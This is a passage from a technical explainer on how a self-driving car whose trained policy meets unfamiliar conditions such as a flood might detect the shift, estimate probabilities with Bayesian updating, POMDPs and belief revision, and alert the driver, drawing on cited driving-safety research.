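# What a self-driving car should do when its trained policy no longer fits: resolving its beliefs and alerting the driver

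## The problem of a car trained in fair weather that meets a flood

A self-driving car steers and sets its speed by a policy, a rule that maps what the car senses to what it does. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but many now train a neural network on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving, adjusting it until its commands come close to those in the data. A policy trained this way tends to work in conditions that resemble its training data. In other conditions it can fail badly, and the car then needs another way to decide what to do.

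Raja, Leshchenko and Kim use a flash flood as their example in *Leveraging Conflict to Bridge Cognitive Reasoning and Generative Algorithms*, a paper for the 2023 AAAI Fall Symposium. A car's vision system has learned to operate in average weather. An unexpected thunderstorm floods the area, and the camera's view is now hazy, with washed-out roads, high water, downed trees and stopped vehicles. The car should detect that its fair-weather policy no longer applies and then, they suggest, "attempt to resolve its beliefs and to communicate the anomaly to the driver". Whether this is good advice depends on how much time the car has and whether anyone in it is ready to drive.

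### Conflict and metalevel control

In Raja and colleagues' terms, the flood is a conflict, meaning a disagreement between an agent's expectations and its observations. An agent here is any program that senses and acts, and its beliefs are the estimates about the world that it stores and uses. Its expectations come partly from a generative model, a network that has learned to predict what the camera should show next, and partly from an explicit store of knowledge. On the flooded road, the model predicts asphalt but the camera shows brown water. Raja and colleagues also count out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or situation than the training data, as a type of conflict.

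A conflict triggers metalevel control, the part of the agent that decides what to reason about and how much, rather than which action to take, such as turning the wheel. In the car, it would decide whether to keep running the fast learned policy, whether to use computing time to look for an explanation for the water, and when to give up looking. It draws on metalevel knowledge, which includes statistics on the strategies that worked in similar situations before.

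Metalevel control is hard because more deliberation does not always produce a better decision, and events may make the result irrelevant before it is ready. It therefore has to estimate the value of further deliberation across several possible futures, and do so quickly, since a car at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres in every second it deliberates.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiment and no algorithm for choosing a response to the flood. It ends with 14 open research questions. The sixth is how metalevel control determines the best course of action once a conflict occurs, which is the problem the car faces in the flood. The ninth is how to measure whether the response was appropriate. Two others are less directly relevant to the choice. The fifth concerns limits on time and computation, and the seventh is whether people must be able to interpret the control policy, which matters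 if the car is to explain its actions to a driver.

Raja and colleagues don't quite settle on one answer either. Early in the paper they write that a car able to recognise the changed environment could quickly adjust its assumptions and its policy, and so perhaps drive on. Later they recommend telling the driver. These are different plans, because a car that has adapted has less need of a driver. They also leave the order of the steps open. In their one worked example, an agent sees a meat dish on the table at dessert. It takes a second look (part of a perception cycle that filters out mistakes), searches its memory for an explanation, reasons at length if it finds none, and probably alerts other people at that point. The delay is harmless at dinner, but on a flooding road the same order could use up the seconds that the driver needs.

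Sikar (2024) argues more bluntly in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that once the current data is more than some measured distance from the training data, the system must give up control, and operation must either halt or pass to a human operator. Sikar supports this only with a toy image-recognition example. Still, the proposal treats halting and handing over as equal options, while the advice to tell the driver omits halting.

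### Why a learned policy keeps driving

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, write the policy of a simple camera-driven car as

$$\pi: I_t \mapsto (\hat\theta_t, \hat g_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $\hat\theta_t$ the steering angle and $\hat g_t$ the throttle. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_\theta\,\mathrm{MSE}(\theta,\hat\theta) + \lambda_g\,\mathrm{MSE}(g,\hat g)$$

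MSE is the mean squared difference between the commands in the training data ($\theta$, $g$) and the network's own, averaged over training images only, and the two $\lambda$s are fixed weights. If none of those images shows a flooded road, the network's response to one was never tested in training. The network will still produce a steering angle and a throttle value, which are its only outputs, so it can't signal that an image is unlike the training data.

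Researchers call the gap between training and use distribution shift. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) measured its effect on driving by testing policies trained in one simulated town on hills, roundabouts, busy streets and abnormal turns. Mallak and Maalouf changed one condition at a time in a simulator built from recorded drives. Going from rural to urban roads reduced performance by about 31%, as did going from day to night. Moderate rain reduced it by only about 7%.

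The rain figure is not very reassuring, because the study varied the weather only between dry, rain and snow, and a flood changes more than the weather. The road surface disappears, traffic stands still, and it may be night. When three conditions changed together, every policy trained without a large pretrained vision model fell below 50% success. Policies that used such a model's features stayed above 85%, so a large shift does not always make a policy fail. The most robust of these took about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for steering, compared with 17 milliseconds for the plain version. A lighter one averaged 84% success across the unfamiliar conditions at roughly 40 milliseconds per image.

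*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of routes in the simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the whole road. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's state still completed about 95% of the altered routes, so almost all of them were drivable.

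For the four strongest models, a combined score fell by only 7.2% where the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 53.6% where it needed a behaviour the models had rarely seen, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When a large wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, stood across the road, all four went from near-perfect scores to zero. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that in these cases the models commonly fell back on lane-following when they should have stopped or waited, as a car should at a flooded road.

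These are simulator results, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that they carry over to real roads, but tests on recorded scenes show a similar problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined six released driving policies on 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. When the pedestrian stood on the planned path itself, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. The test was open-loop, meaning that the researchers judged the plans without having a car carry them out, so it did not measure how many collisions would have followed. It does show that a good rank on the standard benchmarks is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in a new place.

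A policy that fails like this can also look sure of itself. Many of the networks in a car are classifiers, which sort what they see into categories such as "road" and "vehicle". A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each category and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the leading category 94%, and doubling all three gives it 99.7%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it assigned a digit with 91% confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes highly confident far from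 its training data. Far enough away in a given direction, the network's scores change along straight lines, so the gap between the highest score and the next one grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described the general danger that systems may do badly when the distribution changes and "wrongly assume that their performance is good".

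But the proof concerns inputs at unlimited distance, and a camera image cannot get that far away because its pixel values have a maximum. At realistic distances, the evidence is more mixed. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones they classify correctly, and that this difference helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, which is roughly the best prediction possible without using the input.

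This is fairly good for a classifier, whose best guess when ignoring the input is an unsure one, but it may be bad for a driving policy. Under a squared-error loss, the policy's best such guess is the average command in the training data, which for ordinary driving means nearly straight ahead at an ordinary throttle. This would fit the lane-following that Gerstenecker and colleagues observed, although they did not test the explanation. In a flood, this default command would take the car into the water.

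### Where the system should work, and who is driving

Manufacturers deal with unfamiliar conditions first by limiting where the system may run. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. This domain can be very narrow. According to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked on motorways with physically separated carriageways at up to 60 km/h.

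The manufacturer declares this domain in words and numbers, whereas the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. A stretch of motorway can meet every condition the car can check, including road type and permitted speed, and still have water across it that no training image resembles. Checking the declared domain therefore does not replace an alarm that responds to what the sensors pick up.

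Who has to act on the alarm depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels in its standard, from 0 to 5. Its flow chart for designers separates the middle levels by whether the feature needs the driver's supervision in normal operation and whether it relies on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | In a flood |
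|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver | The driver must notice the water, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The driver, on request | The car handles the immediate danger, then asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | The system | The system | The car must reach a safe state by itself |

The levels describe roles rather than conduct, so under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road while a driver-assistance feature is on still has the role of driver. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explained that a Level 3 car cannot sensibly hand over control when safety depends on the next few moments. It has to manage all such situations itself and turn to the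 driver afterwards. It may sometimes be able to pull over by itself, but it stays at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee this (a bridge may have no hard shoulder).

Raja and colleagues do not say which level of automation their car has, and what their advice means depends on the level. At Level 2, the driver should already have seen the water, so a message from the car is a backup. A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to alert, but it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends advice while the car continues to drive itself. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, places Waymo's robotaxis at this level, and Waymo has already issued a recall because of flooded roads.

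The advice fits Level 3 best, but carmakers are leaving Level 3, mostly for commercial reasons. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both dropped their systems for now. S&P Global (2026) describes an option that cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked in few places and regularly switched itself off, and BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make it profitable. Meanwhile, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* (Autohaus, 2026) describes robotaxis as advancing. That leaves mainly cars whose driver is supposed to watch the whole time and cars with no driver.

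### From alarm to fallback

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 60 km/h towards a dip in the motorway where half a metre of water has collected. Six things have to happen for this to end well.

1. An alarm goes off: a monitor in the car registers that the camera images no longer match what the policy was trained on.
2. The car revises its beliefs, from "wet asphalt" to "probably deep water".
3. It chooses a response. It could drive on, slow down, stop, or ask for help.
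4. If it chooses to ask, it alerts the driver with a takeover request.
5. The driver takes over, which means looking up, understanding the scene and braking or steering in time.
6. If the driver does not, the car falls back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop that it carries out alone.

A failure at any step can undo the others. If the alarm doesn't go off, none of the later steps begins. If it goes off but the car mistakes the flood for wet asphalt, the car has no reason to stop or call anyone. Even a correct belief may not lead to the right action. On one of the blocked roads in *Fail2Drive*, a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit it. If the car asks for help but the driver mistakes the chime for a seat-belt reminder, the driver doesn't learn what the car has diagnosed. A driver who understands the warning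 but needs two seconds more than the distance allows will end up in the water unless the car has already begun to brake by itself. If the car brakes too late, it can complete its manoeuvre and still be at the bottom of the dip with water rising around the doors.

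## From an alarm to a probability that the policy no longer fits

When a car approaches a flood, an alarm means only that a number has crossed a threshold. To choose between driving on, braking and calling the driver, the car needs a belief, such as a 30% probability that deep water lies ahead. Calculating that probability from the alarm takes only a little arithmetic, but it requires several quantities that are hard to measure for floods.

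### What sets off the alarm

Most alarms for learned driving policies measure a network's error in reconstructing the current camera image or predicting the next one, or how much several models differ in the actions they output.

The rebuilding is the job of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. If it has seen only ordinary driving in training, it reconstructs ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The difference between image and copy, averaged over all pixels, is the reconstruction error. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle on this idea. They fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for quantities that are always positive) to the errors from normal driving, and placed the threshold $\theta$ where only a chosen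 share $\epsilon$ of normal errors should exceed it:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of normal errors no larger than $x$. The error was first averaged over several frames so that one odd frame would not set off the alarm.

They then ran three driving networks on three simulated tracks while rain, snow, fog and darkness came and went. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the version of the monitor that caught the most crashes and departures from the road raised the alarm before 77% of them (405 of 526). It gave false alarms in 11.9% of the harmless stretches in altered conditions and in 4.6% of those in normal conditions, the latter close to the 5% expected from the fitted curve. Because harmless stretches far outnumbered dangerous ones, there were 1,027 false alarms, and only 28% of all alarms came before a crash or departure. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, false alarms in normal conditions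 fell to 0.2%, but the monitor missed 44% of the crashes and departures.

Raja and colleagues rely on prediction error instead. SelfOracle also had a version of this, a network that predicted each frame from the previous ones. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the network gave no false alarms in normal driving but caught only about 10% of the failures. Across all thresholds, it separated dangerous from harmless stretches nearly as well as the best autoencoder, so the low detection rate was probably due to the threshold rather than the signal.

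*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats prediction errors as a stream whose statistics change at an unknown moment, when the car enters unfamiliar conditions. The designer of a detector has to choose how large a change triggers the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay, so the car drives less far before the alarm goes off, but it also produces more false alarms.

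Disagreement between networks can help detect unfamiliar situations because networks that start training from different random values tend to agree where data were plentiful and diverge elsewhere. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) used ten networks to drive a simulated lorry on a one-way motorway. Each network estimated the value of every available action, and they measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. This ratio settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, so they set the threshold at 0.02. It rose above 0.2 when the lorry met an oncoming vehicle, which never occurred in training.

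In another test a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. A standard single network braked too late and hit it. The ten networks' average also favoured keeping the same speed, but their disagreement crossed the threshold as soon as the obstacle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and a fallback rule braked hard in time. This was a simulation in which the program received the exact position and speed of every vehicle nearby, and a camera in a flood supplies nothing so clean. (Robust imitative planning, a related method, uses an ensemble directly to choose the plan.)

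The disagreement can also be between two separately built systems. In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues compared the steering of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with that of a network they had trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. If the differences over one second added up to more than a threshold, they predicted a disengagement, in which the driver takes back control or Autopilot gives it up.

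Fridman and colleagues report that disagreement between the two systems predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that people had judged tricky. In the experiment, however, 90.4% is the accuracy on test periods drawn equally from disengagements and uneventful driving, and disengagements make up far less of real driving. The data contain 6,500 disengagements, which at the six seconds each that the study used fill about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the method missed 9.6% of disengagements and raised false alarms in 9.6% of uneventful periods, only about one alarm in five would belong to a disengagement. Agreement between the systems is also weak evidence that the policy fits, because two systems that were never trained on flooded roads may both steer into one.

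### What the alarm leaves out

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested newer monitors on real and synthetic images, some showing bad weather. They passed images through a large pretrained vision network, built a statistical model of the features that ordinary driving produces, and counted an image as unfamiliar if its features were improbable under this model. These monitors recognised unfamiliar images better than established methods did. When they filtered out the images that scored as unfamiliar, a network that labels each part of a scene performed notably better on the rest. One of their measures is the share of unusual images that a monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images.

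At that setting the monitor rejects the other 5% of normal images. At ten camera images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on a dry road. Averaging over frames, as SelfOracle does, would remove many of these alarms but would add some delay.

Even a correct alarm shows only that something is unusual, not what caused it or how dangerous it is. The alarm would probably go off for a carnival float but might miss a smooth sheet of water that looks like wet asphalt.

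Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found only a loose connection between unfamiliarity and failure. They took a network that maps lanes from camera images and scored how unusual its internal features were compared with those in training. They stress that this score is "not a failure probability". They tested it using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed frame scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. The unfamiliarity scores reached 0.636 to 0.729. Monitors trained on labelled failures reached up to 0.825, and the best of them used only the finished map, not the network's internals.

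A second network plans the car's path. A monitor that used the car's own motion, its driving command and the planned path predicted this network's large errors with an AUROC of 0.924, while one that used internal features reached 0.868. So monitors that learn from failures do better than the unfamiliarity score, but they need labelled failures, which are scarce for flooded roads. The unfamiliarity score may be all that is available in a flood.

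Failures also occur in ordinary scenes. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways. Their disagreements exposed failures mostly in seemingly normal situations, where an alarm for unusual images would be unlikely to go off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such alarms as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the context and the model's conclusions.

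### Looking again

There are so many false alarms that a car would spend nearly all its time on them if it reasoned at length about each one. Raja and colleagues therefore put a filter, the perception cycle, between the camera and the slower reasoning.

1. The car predicts. It takes in a small part of the scene in detail and the rest coarsely, and retrieves memories that fit the context. A generative model uses them to fill in the coarse part and to predict the next frame.
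2. It compares what it now perceives with the prediction from a moment before.
3. If the difference is too great, it looks again from a slightly different angle. A real object should look almost the same after so small a move, while a perceptual mistake will usually disappear.
4. If the surprise persists, the car interrupts its normal routine and starts the slower search for an explanation. If the surprise has gone, the car treats it as a mistake and carries on.

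A moving car gets a new angle without any extra movement, since at 60 km/h the camera travels 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. But the filter removes only mistakes that come and go, and a shadow that looks like water will still look like water 1.7 metres further on. The comparison in the second step may also miss a change that builds up slowly. If the water on the road deepens gradually, each frame may be close to what the model predicted from the last one. SelfOracle's autoencoder avoids this problem because it compares each image with ordinary driving rather than with the previous frame.

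In a flood, the second look would have to test for water, and existing tests are poor. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove a car close to real floodwater and other water on roads near Brisbane, and ran several water detectors on the camera images. They scored each detector by the overlap between the area it marked as water and the true area, divided by the total area the two covered. One detector, trained on one of the five locations, scored 87% there but 7% to 31% at the other four. None of the other detectors scored above 43% at any location.

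All of them had difficulty with water further away, where the car would still have room to brake. Shadows and uneven surfaces caused false detections, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. The lidar often got no return from the water, so a gap in its data is a useful hint of water but doesn't show how deep it is. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) likewise describes current driving systems as largely blind to standing water and unable to estimate its depth or whether a car could get through.

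### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns an alarm into a probability. Write $D$ for deep water on the road ahead and $A$ for the alarm. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(\text{not } D\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(A\mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of deep water before the alarm. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how often the alarm goes off when there is deep water divided by how often it goes off when there isn't.

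The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that on a rainy day one stretch of road in 1,000 has deep water on it, and that the alarm goes off on 95% of those stretches and on 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 stretches, 100 have deep water, and the alarm goes off on 95 of them. It also goes off on 1,998 of the 99,900 stretches without deep water. The probability of deep water after an alarm is therefore 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5%.

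The car then checks again with a test that detects water in 90% of deep-water cases and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to about 30%. If the car has received a flood warning for the area, and one stretch in 50 there has deep water, the same two updates raise the probability to about 90%.

| | No flood warning | Flood warning |
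|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.1% | 2% |
| After the alarm | 4.5% | 49% |
| After a positive second look | 30% | 90% |
| After a negative second look | 0.5% | 10% |

The warning multiplies the odds by about 20, more than twice as much as the second look. It requires no camera, so a monitor that scores only images cannot use it.

The last row is a problem for the perception cycle. Raja and colleagues write that if the surprise is gone at the second look, it is safe to assume a mistake. This is reasonable without a warning, because the probability of deep water falls to 0.5%, but with a warning the car would resume normal driving at a 10% risk. The cycle as they describe it applies the same rule in both cases, even though the risk that remains after a second look depends on what the car knew beforehand.

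The 2% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Flood warnings go out in heavy rain, which makes images unusual whether or not the road is flooded. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% in altered conditions. If the rate in the example is 12% instead of 2%, the probabilities with a flood warning drop from 49% and 90% to about 14% and 59%.

### Why more frames add so little

The program should not count every frame as a fresh second look, worth a factor of 9. If it did, the probability would rise from 4.5% to 99.7% in only four frames, which takes 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second.

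The multiplication is valid only if the errors in different frames are independent once the true state of the road is fixed, and successive frames from one camera are not. They share the lens, the light, the raindrops on the glass and the network that interprets them. The correct rule for two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ is

$$P(o_1, o_2 \mid D) = P(o_1 \mid D)\,P(o_2 \mid o_1, D)$$

and likewise without deep water. Suppose a shadow has fooled the detector once and will fool it again in the next frame 95% of the time, while a detector that has found real water finds it again 98% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) The second frame then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and the car has learned almost nothing from it. Averaging over frames, as in SelfOracle, smooths out flicker but leaves a persistent error in place.

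The same caution applies to the example above, where the alarm and the second look may use the same camera. The 10% must be the false detection rate among scenes that have already set off the alarm, which is probably higher than the rate on ordinary road. Evidence with a different source of error is stronger, such as a hole in the lidar data, a row of stopped cars or a flood warning. Even these are not fully independent, since heavy rain can degrade the camera and the lidar at once.

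### Letting the belief choose the program

The example keeps the road fixed while the car makes up its mind. In reality the car moves and the water may rise. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model for this situation, in which an agent acts without knowing the true state of the world. It keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each possible state $s$. After an action $a$ and an observation $\omega$, the new belief is

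$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(a, s', \omega) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the sum uses it to carry the old belief forward. $O(a,s',\omega)$ is the probability of observation $\omega$ in the new state $s'$ after action $a$, so states that make the sensor readings more likely gain weight. The constant $\eta$ rescales the results to add up to 1. If the state never changes, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, as in the flood example. The formula includes the action because what the car does affects what it will see. For example, edging forward may reveal more than waiting.

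Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), use this update to decide which of several programs should drive. Their car has a regular program that assumes a clear road, and separate programs, called exception handlers, for when that assumption fails. The belief gives a probability to each possible exception and to there being none. They divide the space of possible beliefs into regions and assign a program to each. When the belief strongly favours normal conditions, it lies in a large region where the regular program keeps running. If it shifts to favour a parked car in the lane, for example, it enters a smaller region where the handler for stationary obstacles takes over.

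The regular program runs for a fixed period and a handler runs until it finishes. Each then returns a signal, such as "still blocked", which the car uses as an observation when it next updates its belief. If the belief is too uncertain, the car can wait or edge forward to find out more.

One handler is always present, and it transfers control to the driver for any exception that has no program of its own. Raja and colleagues' advice to tell the driver therefore becomes the default, which the car needs less often as engineers add handlers. Dividing the work into programs also keeps the calculation small. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that a single model of a network with 30 junctions and three types of obstacle would have over a million states, too many to solve.

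The simulated test route had twelve obstacles. Three were stationary, three stopped and started, three moved erratically, and three were of a type the car could not recognise. An obstacle counted as an incident if it would have led to a collision or endless waiting.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Time under automatic control | Transfers to the driver | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
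| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver, stationary | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, stationary, stop-and-go | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver and all three obstacle handlers | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

They also ran the complete system in a prototype car on a real road, with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They judge it effective there but give no figures.

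The zeros in the table depend on the model's assumption that the driver can resolve any exception. Transferring control took 8 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 133 metres. Svegliato and colleagues also prove that each obstacle handler will always succeed, but the proof assumes that the car can stop and wait safely until the obstacle clears, which is not true of a car waiting in a dip while the water rises. The boundaries of the regions can't be set from the belief alone, because they also depend on the consequences of each response.

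### Competing explanations in words

The car in that system needs a list of exceptions that engineers wrote in advance. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, let a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text, write the list during the drive. DriveMind keeps four hypotheses about the scene in ordinary sentences, for instance that a cyclist near the crossing is about to ride out. Each has a weight, and all four start equal. With each new image the model rewrites the hypotheses and gives every one a score $s$ for how well it fits. The weights then change by

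$$\tilde w_t^k = w_{t-1}^k \, e^{s_t^k/\beta}$$

where $k$ numbers the hypotheses and $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores count. The program rescales the weights to add up to 1. When too much weight collects on one hypothesis, it draws a new set and replaces near-duplicates with different explanations, so that the alternatives do not die out.

Shi and colleagues tested DriveMind on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score was 81.37 out of 100, compared with 68.50 for the same system working from a single interpretation, and it completed 54.09% of routes without a fault, up from 41.36%. The gains were largest where the car had to predict what others would do. Success in giving way rose from 30% to 70%. At junctions with traffic lights, where the rule matters more than anyone's intentions, success fell from 12% to 4%.

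Keeping more hypotheses may not explain the whole gain. The driving score was only 70.00 with two hypotheses, which covered just going straight and stopping. The set of four added slowing down and changing lanes, so the car also had more manoeuvres to consider.

On a simulated foggy road with a pedestrian at the side, the weight on slowing down rose to 0.99. Shi and colleagues say the weights are not calibrated, so this does not mean a 99% probability. The scoring instruction is to rate how well a hypothesis fits what the car should do now, so the score mixes a judgement about the scene with one about the action. The formula also multiplies in a new score at every update, even when the new image shows the same fog as the last, so the problem of dependent frames recurs here.

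Timing is the other difficulty. The car updates its hypotheses about twice a second but plans its path about ten times a second, using the latest belief. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just after an update, the car can travel about 8 metres at 60 km/h before the next update begins. Shi and colleagues attribute failures of this kind mainly to late updates and to a lack of visual evidence, as when something stays hidden for a long time. Faster updates would help with the pedestrian. A flood is in view for several seconds, so half a second matters less than whether any of the four hypotheses includes deep water.

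### When the true cause is not on the list

The main weakness of all these methods is that they only move probability between explanations already under consideration. In the POMDP formula, a state with probability zero stays at zero unless $T$ allows another state to lead to it, and a state that the designers left out has no probability to update.

The rescaling makes the omission hard to see. Suppose the car considers only wet asphalt and a shadow, at 50% each, and the camera then shows a brown, moving surface. Suppose also that such an image has a probability of 1% if the surface is wet asphalt and 0.1% if it is a shadow (these figures are again invented). Both explain the image poorly, but wet asphalt makes it ten times more likely than a shadow does, so the update raises the car's confidence in wet asphalt from 50% to 91%, even though the surface is neither.

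Before $\eta$ rescaled the numbers, the image had a probability of only 0.55% under the two explanations combined. A car that kept track of this total could treat a very low value as a sign that its list of explanations was incomplete. This is a surprise signal much like the original alarm, and it has the same false alarms.

Bogdoll notes that many learning systems make a closed-world assumption, meaning a fixed set of known classes. Svegliato and colleagues allow for an obstacle of unknown type and refer it to the driver, but this works only if the car can tell that it does not recognise the obstacle. DriveMind can in principle describe any cause, but Shi and colleagues caution that their results do not show that it covers every case, and none of its four manoeuvres is a call for help. Logical diagnosis can at least establish that a set of beliefs cannot all be true, without needing a probability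 for each cause.

A designer can also add "something else" to the list. The update then needs a probability for every possible observation under that entry, including the brown, moving surface, and the designer has little basis for choosing one when nobody has thought of the cause. If the probability is too low, the car still concludes that it is seeing wet asphalt, and if it is too high, the car alerts the driver to every odd reflection.

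## Reasoning about contradictory beliefs

Suppose the car approaching the flooded dip has a map that shows an open road and a camera that shows a smooth surface, but the cars ahead have stopped where there is no junction or traffic light. Bayesian updating would need likelihoods that nobody has for floods. A program can instead store its beliefs as sentences and look for those that cannot all be true, but it still has to decide which one to give up.

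Classical logic gives no guidance when beliefs contradict each other. The car infers from the map that the road ahead is passable ($P$), and from the stopped cars that it isn't (not-$P$). From $P$ it can infer "$P$, or the car should accelerate", because an "or" sentence needs only one true part. But not-$P$ rules out the first part, so the car must conclude that it should accelerate. The same steps prove that it should brake, or that today is Tuesday. A program that follows these rules faithfully ends up believing every sentence it can express, which Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) call the swamping problem in *The metacognitive loop I*.

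### Which belief to give up

In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of how to repair a set of beliefs. They start from a belief set $K$, which contains some sentences and everything that follows from them, and define three operations on it.

- Expansion, $K + \varphi$, adds the sentence $\varphi$ and everything that now follows. It gives up nothing, so the result may be contradictory.
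- Contraction, $K \div \varphi$, removes $\varphi$. If other beliefs imply $\varphi$, some of those have to go too, or it would come straight back.
- Revision, $K * \varphi$, adds $\varphi$ and keeps the set consistent. It first removes whatever rules $\varphi$ out and then adds $\varphi$:

$$K * \varphi = (K \div \neg\varphi) + \varphi$$

The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary. To contract $K$ by $\varphi$, the agent finds the maximal subsets of $K$ that do not imply $\varphi$, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Gärdenfors and Makinson later supplied a criterion for "best" called entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to lose them, so that the least entrenched are given up first. A belief can never rank above its consequences, because giving up a consequence requires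 giving up the belief too.

In the flood example, suppose the car starts with three beliefs: the map is up to date here, a road that an up-to-date map shows as open is passable, and cars stop away from junctions only when the road is impassable. Together these imply that the cars ahead have not stopped. When the car sees that they have stopped, it must give up at least one of the three beliefs.

| Belief given up | What the car then concludes | Likely response |
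|---|---|---|
| The map is up to date here | The map is wrong and the road is impassable | Stop |
| Roads shown as open are passable | The map is right, but something blocks the road today | Stop |
| Stopped cars mean an impassable road | The cars stopped for some other reason | Drive on |

In a flood, the second row is true. But each row gives up exactly one belief, so minimal change cannot choose between them, and the entrenchment ranking alone determines the choice. The camera does not help either, because a smooth surface fits dry asphalt and still water equally well. The belief that the surface is smooth therefore contradicts nothing, and revision keeps it.

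The theory includes no method for ranking the beliefs. A designer could rank each belief by how often it has proved right, but most of that experience would come from ordinary days, when open roads are nearly always passable and stopped cars are often just waiting for someone. A ranking learned that way could favour the third row, for much the same reason that the fair-weather policy keeps driving.

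Another problem is that revision always accepts the new sentence, even though the car's detector may have mistaken parked cars for stopped ones. The original theory also describes only one revision at a time and gives no ranking of beliefs for the next one. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis add that standard approaches do not deal with reasoning while a contradiction is still present, and that they neglect the passing of time. For example, "the road is passable" may be true when the car first checks and false by the time it arrives.

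### Reasoning in steps

Active logic, which Perlis and others developed, addresses both of these complaints. Every inference takes one time step, and the program has a belief about which step it is now. If it holds $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$" at step $i$, it gains $B$ at step $i+1$ and not before. At any moment it therefore has only the conclusions it has actually drawn, and a contradiction cannot flood it with nonsense all at once. A further rule watches for direct contradictions:

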